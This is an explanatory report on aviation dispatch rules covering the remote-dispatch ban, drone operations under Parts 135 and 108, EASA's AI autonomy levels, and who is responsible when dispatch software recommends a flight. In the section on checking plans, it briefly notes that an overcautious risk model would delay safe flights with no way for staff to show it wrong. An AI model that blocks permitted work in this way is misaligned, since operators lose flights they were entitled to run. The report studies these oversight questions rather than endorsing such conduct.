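Section 420 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 prohibits aircraft dispatchers from working outside an air carrier's designated dispatch or flight following centre. It also added section 44748 to Title 49 of the United States Code, which covers dispatcher certificates and the staffing, equipment and security of the centres. If an emergency or other event disables a centre, the airline may dispatch from another location for up to 14 consecutive days before it needs FAA approval to continue.

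Congress was responding to a practice that began during the pandemic. In March 2020 the FAA started allowing a few airlines, case by case, to dispatch flights from outside their usual dispatch centers, and the first four did so from employees' homes. The House transportation committee wrote to the FAA with safety concerns in November 2022.

The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), a proposed rule published in May, would write the ban on remote dispatching into Part 121. The statute already contains the ban, so the rule would mainly add details. An airline that used an alternate location would have to tell its FAA office within 24 hours. It should also consider whether the location has a secure internet connection, proper communication equipment and freedom from distractions. The FAA took comments until July 21, 2026.

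There is little evidence that the ban on remote dispatching improves safety. The FAA acknowledges that no accidents were associated with the practice and that it can't estimate the benefits of stopping it. It expects the ban to impose no costs, because no airline currently dispatches remotely. Congress acted on concern rather than evidence of harm, although the absence of such accidents at a handful of airlines over a few years doesn't prove that the practice was safe.

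The ban makes responsibility easy to trace. If an airline flight leaves with too little fuel, the FAA can identify the dispatcher who released it, inspect the room where they were working and take action against their certificate. The captain shares responsibility for the release, so the FAA can question two certificate holders.

Under section 420, dispatchers must work in an approved centre, but they can accept every route the software suggests and still comply. The proposal doesn't restrict where the software runs, so it could be on a server in another state. An airline still couldn't let the software release domestic flights by itself, because Part 121 requires a certificated dispatcher for each one.

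Requiring staff to work in a centre and requiring them to hold a dispatcher certificate are separate safeguards, as airlines' charter and cargo flights show. The staff who follow these flights need no dispatcher certificate, but the director of operations must authorise them to exercise operational control, and the proposal would require them, like dispatchers, to work only from a centre. The FAA describes their centres and dispatchers' centres as largely identical in features and setup.

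The FAA's proposed rule amends only Part 121 and would not apply the ban to Part 135. However, the statute refers to "air carriers", a term that in federal law can include charter companies. A charter company that chooses to employ certificated dispatchers and lets them work from home should therefore ask its inspector whether section 44748 affects them.

Requiring every five-person charter company to build a dispatch centre would be expensive, and the evidence for it is weak. But a company could cheaply get much of the traceability a centre would provide by recording who approved each release and where they were. It would then know whether the manager who approved a 2 a.m. recovery plan was at a desk with the official forecast open or at home using a phone.

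### Delivery drones under Part 135

Software already assigns and launches flights under Part 135. Drone delivery is one of the more complex operations now conducted under Part 135, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Wing received the first Part 135 certificate for drone delivery in April 2019, followed by Amazon Prime Air in 2020 and Zipline in 2022.

Drone delivery companies need exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a cockpit, such as those about papers carried on board. But the company is still responsible for operational control under § 135.77 and must still designate a PIC under § 135.109, because neither rule depends on the pilot being in the aircraft. A customer who places an order starts the process that leads to a launch, but has no more operational control than a charter passenger who requests a departure time.

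A pilot who supervises many drones has little time to judge each launch. If one pilot supervises 20 drones and each makes three deliveries an hour, the software launches a flight every minute on average. Spending ten seconds on each launch would take up a sixth of the pilot's hour, and ten seconds is not long enough to study the weather, the route and the battery. The pilot must therefore decide earlier and for many flights at once, for example whether the wind over the neighbourhood is low enough to keep delivering this afternoon.

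Charter companies have a similar option, since A008 lets one finding cover a series of flights. It suits drone operations better because their flights are short and alike, stay within an area the company has studied, and may carry only a food order. A charter company's next four legs might involve three airports, two crews and thunderstorms, so a finding made in the morning goes out of date much sooner.

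Drone delivery shows that Part 135 can accommodate software that launches aircraft, provided the FAA examines the operation and attaches conditions. That doesn't mean a charter company may do the same under its ordinary OpSpecs. The number of aircraft per pilot is also a safety limit, because a pilot who can comfortably watch 20 drones in calm weather may struggle if six need attention at once.

### The Part 108 proposal

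In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The drones would fly at or below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their loads. They could not carry people, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Lower-risk operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate and a safety management system.

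Part 108 would have no pilot in command. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need any pilot certificate.

The FAA reused the language of pilot authority for the supervisor in Part 108. The current rule for small drones, in eCFR's *Remote pilot in command*, makes the remote pilot "directly responsible for" the drone system and "the final authority" on its operation, which closely follows § 91.3. The Part 108 preamble, as DroneXL quotes it, gives the supervisor the same direct responsibility and final authority for "all unmanned aircraft" in the operation.

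| Rules | Who has final authority | Over what | Pilot certificate needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107, small drones | Remote pilot in command | The drone system that pilot is operating | Yes |
| Part 135, charter and drone delivery | Pilot in command | The aircraft on that pilot's flight | Yes |
| Part 108, as proposed | Operations supervisor | All the operator's drones | No |

A charter captain can look at the runway and refuse a takeoff, but a supervisor with final authority over 60 drones will rarely decide about a particular flight. The supervisor will mostly exercise that authority by setting limits, training staff and choosing when to suspend operations.

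The fact sheet lists the flight coordinator as a required position, but according to DroneXL a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it. With the FAA's acceptance, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience on the make and model in the past 12 months. They could change the drone's speed, altitude or heading through simple controls, but could not fly it with a joystick.

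If strong gusts arrive during the dinner rush, a PIC under Part 135 has the authority to stop the flights under their command, even if the company wants them to continue. The Part 108 proposal combines the company's approval and the pilot's in one position, the supervisor. The supervisor might have set a wind limit that morning, which the software would apply to each launch. If the limit is too high, a coordinator who notices can intervene, but no one would have the independent final authority that a PIC has.

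The FAA calls this a "corporate responsibility model". It explains in its preamble that because control of drones is shifting from humans to systems, certain responsibilities should shift from individuals to organisations. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, likewise describes the compliance burden as moving from the pilot to the operating organisation.

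Part of the FAA's reasoning for removing the pilot's role from drone parcel flights weighs against doing the same for charter flights. In the preamble, the FAA observes that the drone industry relies on technology because its aircraft have no responsible person on board who can ensure the flight's safety. A charter jet has a captain on board, so that reason does not apply.

### Supervising the suppliers

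The proposal would also require much more of suppliers than Part 135 requires of dispatch software vendors. Drone manufacturers would have to test their aircraft against industry standards that the FAA accepts, and keep records of the tests and any configuration changes. "Automated data service providers", which would help keep drones apart from each other and from other aircraft, would need FAA approval and would have to keep compliance data and a record of software revisions.

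Operators would report failures of these services to the FAA. They would also record each flight's path and the names of the people assigned to it. A company could act as its own data provider, but the FAA would then regulate it in that role as well.

The charter company whose vendor halved the icing score could protect itself only by contract. Under the Part 108 approach, a supplier of a safety service would owe some duties directly to the regulator. If the FAA let charter companies depend more heavily on dispatch software, this requirement would be the most useful part of Part 108 to copy, because a small company would struggle to audit a large supplier.

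Industry groups and many operators criticized the staffing rules, complaining that the simplified controls effectively rule out traditional piloting, according to DLA Piper's (2025) later summary of the comments. The proposal also requires supervisors and coordinators to be familiar with airspace and flight restrictions, but Michelle Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, argued in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that it sets no standard for proving this. She objected to the lack of formal qualifications and would require an FAA certificate like a dispatcher's, with an examination and recurrent training.

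Her objection is persuasive for coordinators. Someone who intervenes only when the automation fails gets little practice, and five hours on a drone that mostly flies itself may include no failures. For supervisors, the difference from Part 135 is smaller than it looks, since Part 135 already relies on companies to judge whether their managers have suitable training, experience and expertise. But a Part 135 director of operations generally also needs a pilot certificate, while a Part 108 supervisor would undergo a government background check without having to take a government knowledge test.

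The final rule may change this. The FAA had received more than a million comments on the proposal by January 2026, and that month it reopened the comment period for questions about right of way and electronic position signals. It sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the rule's contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the statutory deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Part 108 is not yet in force, and delivery companies continue to fly under Part 135.

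### A cargo airplane with its pilot on the ground

Reliable Robotics, a California company, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that many small cargo carriers use. In 2023, it flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. The company plans to fly automated cargo aircraft through its own Part 135 airline.

A Caravan weighs several times the Part 108 limit and flies far above 400 feet, so the drone proposal wouldn't cover it, and Part 135 would still require a PIC. The wording of § 91.3 would stay the same if that pilot moved to a control room, but the pilot would learn about ice on the wing or a rough-running engine in a different way.

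The plan puts the automation's developer and the airline that holds the certificate under common ownership. The airline can get an explanation of a software change more easily from its parent than from an outside vendor. But the parent would still be an outside party under A008, so its engineers could build the system and advise on its limits but could not exercise first-tier control unless the airline also employed them directly.

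The FAA must approve the system that flies the airplane, but apparently need not approve the ground software that chooses its departure time and fuel load. A thoroughly tested autopilot could therefore carry out a plan that nobody outside the airline had examined, with no pilot aboard to notice that the weather looks worse than forecast.

### Europe's levels of AI

European rules also hold the operator responsible. The EU's air operations regulation defines operational control as the responsibility for starting, continuing, ending or diverting a flight in the interest of safety, whereas the American definition refers to the exercise of authority. The operator must have a system for exercising operational control but doesn't have to employ a licensed dispatcher.

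Europe adds a scale for describing how much an AI system does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and set out its approach in *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The roadmap defines AI broadly as technology that produces "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This includes statistical methods and systems built on written rules, as well as machine learning. The support vector model that Jeff Reis uses for go/no-go decisions would count, and a much simpler expert system might too.

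EASA had earlier focused on machine learning, but it widened the scope partly because aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants back to systems based on explicit knowledge. This is similar to Reis's argument for simple models.

EASA's guidance divides AI applications into three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 is assistance to a person, level 2 is teaming between a person and a program, and level 3 is advanced automation. The dispatch examples below apply this scale but do not come from EASA.

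| Level | Division of work | Example in dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The program gathers or analyses information | It flags a late flight and a tight turnaround |
| 1B | The program supports the person's decision | It ranks three crews or recommends "no-go" |
| 2A | The person directs the decision and the program carries it out | A manager picks a plan, and the program notifies the crew and files the flight plan |
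| 2B | The program decides and acts under a person's supervision | A plan takes effect in ten minutes unless the manager objects |
| 3A | The program decides and acts, and a person steps in when alerted | It releases routine flights and calls the manager about unusual ones |
| 3B | The program decides and acts without supervision | It releases every flight |

Most software that recommends dispatch decisions belongs at level 1B. By its maker's description, Jeppesen ForeFlight's Augmented Ops Control would too, but its human oversight is adjustable. A customer who let the agent's preferred option take effect by default would move the same product to level 2B.

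For a Part 135 company, the important boundary is between levels 2A and 2B. At 2A, a named manager can make the finding that A008 requires before the program acts, whereas at 2B a manager may watch attentively, not intervene, and never make that finding. The phrase "human-AI teaming" in a sales brochure could describe either level, so a buyer should ask what happens if nobody responds to the program.

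EASA's levels describe how a system is designed to work, which can differ from how people use it. A manager who approves every ranking in four seconds is using a level 1B tool much as if it were 2B. The tool's level would not show this, but a company's log might.

### What Europe would require of human oversight

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal offers technical specifications and guidance for making level 1 and 2 AI systems trustworthy, including how people should work with them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this material to particular parts of aviation. The specifications are a draft until EASA completes that work, and draft or final, they have no force under Part 135.

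The November proposal follows the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Under the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. American dispatch rules contain nothing comparable. A008 requires the manager to have sufficient knowledge but does not require the software's designer to make that knowledge easy to get.

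However, dispatch software may fall outside the Act's main route into aviation law. In its roadmap, written when the Act was still a bill, EASA expected the Act's requirements to shape future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. It did not list air operations, the branch of European law that covers how an operator plans and releases a flight. A European charter company buying a planning agent could therefore find, like its American counterpart, that regulators have given much more attention to software used in aircraft and air traffic control than to software used by schedulers.

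## Whether responsibility can stay with people

American and European rules keep responsibility for a flight with a company or a person. It is a separate question whether that is fair when software has done most of the analysis.

Suppose a storm closes a charter company's home airport one evening. A planning program assigns six of the nine available crews to the company's six aircraft, and the director of operations approves the plan. One of the flights crosses a mountain range. As in the earlier icing example, the program checked the forecasts for both airports but not for the mountains, where the aircraft picks up more ice than it can shed. The captain turns back and lands safely.

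The argument that people remain responsible for this flight is short:

1. Only a person, which in law includes a company, can bear legal responsibility.
2. Section 135.77 makes the certificate holder responsible for operational control, whatever tools it uses.
3. So the charter company is responsible for operational control of this flight, and the program is not.

The challenge adds two premises:

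4. It is fair to hold someone answerable for a decision only if they had enough knowledge and power to decide otherwise.
5. Someone who reviews a recommendation but can't reconstruct it may lack both.

The first argument is about a company's legal position, and the challenge is mostly about whether it is fair to blame an individual. Both could be right, because the law may correctly hold the company responsible while the director or the captain takes the blame for a decision that neither really made.

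### What the law settles

Only persons can bear legal responsibility today, but lawmakers made companies into legal persons and could do the same for programs. This would achieve little, because a program has no money for a fine and no certificate to lose, so someone else would have to pay. American maritime law already works this way when people sue a ship, since the owner bears the loss.

One objection to the second premise is that operational control means exercising authority. If the program in effect made the decision, nobody exercised authority, and the company seems to have nothing to be responsible for. But § 135.77 makes the company responsible for operational control whether or not anyone exercises it, so a company whose program releases flights unattended has failed to meet that responsibility.

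The conclusion therefore holds, but it establishes only who answers to the FAA for operational control, not who could have prevented the icy flight or who deserves blame for it.

| | Answers to the FAA? | Could have prevented the flight? | Deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter company | Yes, for operational control | Yes, by testing the program or adding its own icing rule | Yes, if it never asked which forecasts the program used |
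| Director of operations | Possibly, for their own part | Yes, by refusing, but the required finding covers the crew and aircraft, not the weather | Only if something should have raised a doubt |
| Captain | Yes, for the preflight duties | Yes, by reading the forecast for the route | Probably, if that forecast showed the ice |
| Vendor | Not for releasing the flight | Yes, by fixing or disclosing the omission | Yes, if it knew and kept quiet |

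### Checking a plan without reconstructing it

How much knowledge and power a person must have before it is fair to hold them responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Suspending a pilot's certificate falls somewhere between the two, since the FAA need not show that the pilot meant to break a rule, but the pilot may lose months of income.

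The objection that it would be unfair to hold the company responsible is weak, because the company had weeks to choose and test the program, could have declined to use it, and earns the fare. The objection is stronger for the director and the captain, who saw the plan for only minutes. Both could have refused the plan, so whether it is fair to hold them responsible depends mainly on what they could have known in that time.

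Here the fifth premise treats comparing every possible plan and checking the chosen one as the same ability. If any crew can fly any aircraft, there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 60,480 ways to match nine crews to six aircraft. The director can't compare them all, as the program can, but doesn't have to know that the chosen plan is the best. OpSpec A008 requires a finding about the six crews and six aircraft in the plan, which takes half an hour at five minutes a pair. Similarly, a captain can work out the minimum fuel without knowing how the program calculated its figure.

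A director reviewing a plan recommended by software can know enough to reject it without being able to reproduce it. This is no longer true if the company allows four minutes for the review instead of thirty, or if the screen hides the facts behind the plan.

Some risk scores also can't be fully checked. If a model rates a flight "low risk" because of a pattern in thousands of past trips, the director can check the weather but not whether the model weighed it correctly. A company could let such a score stop a flight or send it to a senior manager, but never count the score as a reason to go. The FAA's air-tour circular treats unofficial weather sources in much the same way. Under this rule, an overcautious model will delay some safe flights, and staff may have no way to show that it is wrong.

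### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA addressed responsibility for AI in July 2024, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency planned to update Version I periodically, but no later version appears to have come out.

One of the FAA's principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency worries that calling a program a copilot makes it unclear who is responsible for safety. It writes that AI may control some flight functions but is "not accountable for anything". In the same passage, it says that when automation takes over a task from people, "responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer".

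These two positions are compatible, since the maker of a tool can be accountable for it. But people in the charter business could easily misread the second, because they often use "operator" to mean the company. In the roadmap, the human operator is a person, typically the pilot. The passage therefore moves responsibility for a task from a pilot to a designer, and does not address the responsibility of the company that holds the certificate.

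The roadmap makes designers and maintainers answerable for the AI unless the law has allocated that responsibility to someone else. According to Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation told a meeting with the FAA and industry that designers and maintainers are accountable for the AI's performance. His summary omits the exception, the part that matters most to a charter company.

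Section 135.77 is a partial allocation of this kind. It makes the company responsible for operational control, and therefore for releasing the icy flight. It doesn't make the company responsible for how well the vendor designed the program, which is mainly a matter for contracts and product liability law. The company and the vendor can therefore be responsible for different failures on the same flight. The roadmap is not a regulation, so it couldn't relieve the company of a duty under § 135.77 even if the FAA had wanted it to.

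Who takes the designer's place in dispatch is less clear. The designer of an aircraft system applies to the FAA for approval and has to show that the system performs its intended function. The roadmap concentrates on aircraft and related systems for use in flight, and mentions dispatch only once, as something AI can support. Later research has a similar focus. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers uses such as flight control and collision avoidance, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Dispatch software on the ground appears to need no design approval, so no designer has to show that it performs its intended function.

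The vendor wrote the code, but the charter company also does some of the design. It sets the thresholds, may choose the weather feed, and decides whether the program waits for approval. The FAA expects a system's designer to specify which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements belong to the system. A charter company does much of this in its operations manual. The company therefore designs the whole arrangement of people and software, of which the vendor designed one part.

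Dispatch has plenty of responsible parties, but the company usually can't supply the evidence an aircraft designer would have to produce about how the software behaves in untried conditions. FlyExclusive might be able to supply it for its own flights, because it developed Contrails FMS. Fly Alliance, its customer, would have to ask flyExclusive for it.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed after training, so its designer can test each version before release. Learning AI keeps changing in use, and the FAA treats assuring its safety as a lower-priority research problem. A charter company could apply this distinction by refusing to buy dispatch software that retrains itself between flights.

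### Whether there is a gap

The best-known argument that sometimes no one is responsible for what a machine does also concerns software that keeps learning. Matthias (2004) called this problem a "responsibility gap". *The responsibility gap* begins with ordinary machines. People who use a machine according to its manual accept responsibility for the results, because they know from the manual what to expect. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

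A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

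A dispatch program with fixed weights is not much like that elevator, because the company can run each new version on old trips before anyone relies on it. Neural networks are harder to inspect, since people can infer what a network has learned only from its responses to test cases, but a company can still run those tests.

Matthias considered having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. The program was meant for places with no expert, and he reasoned that nobody would need it if an expert were available. Charter flying is a counterexample, because Part 135 requires a qualified captain on every flight and dispatch software is still useful. Finding a good plan among 60,480 is much harder than checking the six pairs in it.

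Small charter companies buy software partly because they can't afford more staff, and a defender of Matthias could point out that he also counted supervision as impossible when it costs too much. But a company that gives one manager more plans than anyone could check has still chosen to do so, and can be blamed for that choice. The company has to answer for a bad plan even if the manager doesn't deserve blame for it. This is easy to miss because Matthias generally treated moral and legal responsibility together.

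*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim has some force in charter flying. If a well-tested program wrongly cleared one flight in 100,000, where people would wrongly clear five, and everyone involved took proper care, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that one flight. Matthias himself accepted this for a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, and noted that society spreads such losses through taxes and insurance.

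Passengers can often be compensated without anyone being at fault, as the Montreal Convention shows. Blame also gives people a reason to prevent the next accident, but a safety management system can do part of that job, because the company has to monitor its risk controls even when nobody did anything wrong. Neither compensation nor a safety management system gives an injured passenger an explanation. A company that can only say "the model scored it at 14" hasn't provided one, which is a problem even if it pays promptly.

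### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite danger, that people find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to a complex automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. This misled them into thinking there was too much water, and they shut off emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error.

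Elish sees a similar pattern in aviation. She quotes § 91.3, which makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, and argues that "control has been effectively distributed" but responsibility "has not scaled accordingly". She writes about public blame, not legal liability, so she doesn't show that the FAA or the courts treat pilots unfairly.

The captain of the icy flight partly fits her description, because the captain was the nearest person and the omission was in the vendor's program. But the captain could have read the route forecast and had the legal authority to refuse the flight, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked a vital reading. Her description fits better if the plan reached the captain ten minutes before departure, or if the director had four minutes to check six flights. In those cases the company should give them more time to check, because excusing them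 from checking would not make the flights safer.

Elish also observes that under the FAA's certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault. A vendor's on-screen notice to verify everything can similarly make the user responsible for any mistake that gets through.

People don't always blame the person using the machine. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't tell that anything was wrong, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish notes that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public. A charter company can make a fair inquiry more likely by recording what was on the captain's screen, so that investigators can see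 what the captain could have known.

### Knowing the program and owning the result

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what kind of control a person needs. Their account of "meaningful human control" began in the debate over autonomous weapons, and they also apply it to other systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person who only presses a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but doesn't have meaningful control, and they set two conditions for having it.

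Under the "tracking" condition, the system has to respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for acting. A counterexample is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

A go/no-go program could go wrong in the same way. If a company rarely cancels on its biggest customer, a model trained on its past decisions might learn to approve that customer's trips. The company can test for this by changing one fact at a time. The program's answer should change when severe icing is added to an approved trip, but not when only the customer's name is different. The philosophers say people may need to set a reasonable threshold, for each purpose, for how often a system has to respond correctly. They don't specify one, so the company would have to choose its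 own.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A responsibility gap arises if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the users, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

This may be what happened on the icy flight. Perhaps the vendor's engineers knew that the program ignored the mountains but assumed that captains would check the route. The director knew that the company was responsible but assumed that the program had checked the route, so the engineers and the director each met only half of the condition.

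Part 135 does more to ensure that people accept responsibility than to ensure that they understand the software. A008 requires managers and pilots to have sufficient knowledge of the facts behind their findings, but doesn't expressly require them to know what the program leaves out. A company could close this gap by naming one manager to keep a written list of each program's omissions and sign for its use. The vendor would have to help identify those omissions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty not to make such inquiries unduly difficult.

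In another respect, their account is more permissive than Part 135. They think a person can control a system without approving each action, as long as the person understood it and used it in suitable conditions. A008 allows something similar only within a series of flights that a manager has already considered.

### Four answers compared

These arguments point to four ways of keeping people responsible, and a company or regulator can combine them.

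| Answer | Main strength | Main weakness | Already part of Part 135? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person approves every flight | Someone with authority considers the flight before it leaves | Approval means little if there is no time to check | Largely, though one finding can cover a series of flights |
| The company answers for the whole system | It chose the software and decides how staff use it | A small company may not understand what it bought | Yes |
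| Vendors share responsibility | They know the most about the program | Each side may assume that the other has checked | No |
| Rules limit what software may do | They can prevent decisions that nobody is able to check | They also rule out some useful automation | Indirectly, because people must make certain findings |

Human approval is the safeguard officials propose most readily. In September 2026, the US transportation secretary said that AI would assist air traffic controllers and remain under human oversight, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*. But the director's approval didn't stop the icy flight, because the required finding didn't cover the weather. Approval works best when the person has to give their own reason. The FAA's interim policy for its own staff, *Generative AI Tools and Services*, has a similar rule: employees are responsible for content they generate with AI and may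 not cite it as authority for a decision. A charter company could likewise refuse to accept "the program recommended it" as the reason for a release.

Holding the company responsible does more to address the cause, because the company can test the program and add a rule about mountain routes. It also puts the consequences on the party that chose the software. But the company's responsibility should not replace the captain's, as it would replace the drone pilot's under the Part 108 proposal, because the captain is the one person on board with both the authority to refuse and a strong personal reason to use it.

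Shared responsibility would extend to the vendor's engineers, who are best placed to know that the program doesn't account for the mountains. Their responsibility would have to add to the charter company's, since the company can't transfer its own under A008. A small company has little power to demand information from a large vendor. Matthias made a related point about technology in general, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. The FAA could help without regulating vendors directly, by letting charter companies use dispatch software only if the vendor discloses the software's data sources, known omissions and changes. Some vendors might leave such a small market, but those that stayed would have to give every customer information that a few large customers may already have.

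Limits on automation would prevent some responsibility gaps. A regulator or a company could ban releases that take effect by default, programs that retrain themselves in use, and risk scores that count in favour of going. Charter companies released flights for decades with telephones and paper forecasts, though Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines may be true of some tasks. The limits would cause some delays and inefficiency, and they wouldn't have prevented the icy flight, where a person approved the plan and the program lacked a forecast.
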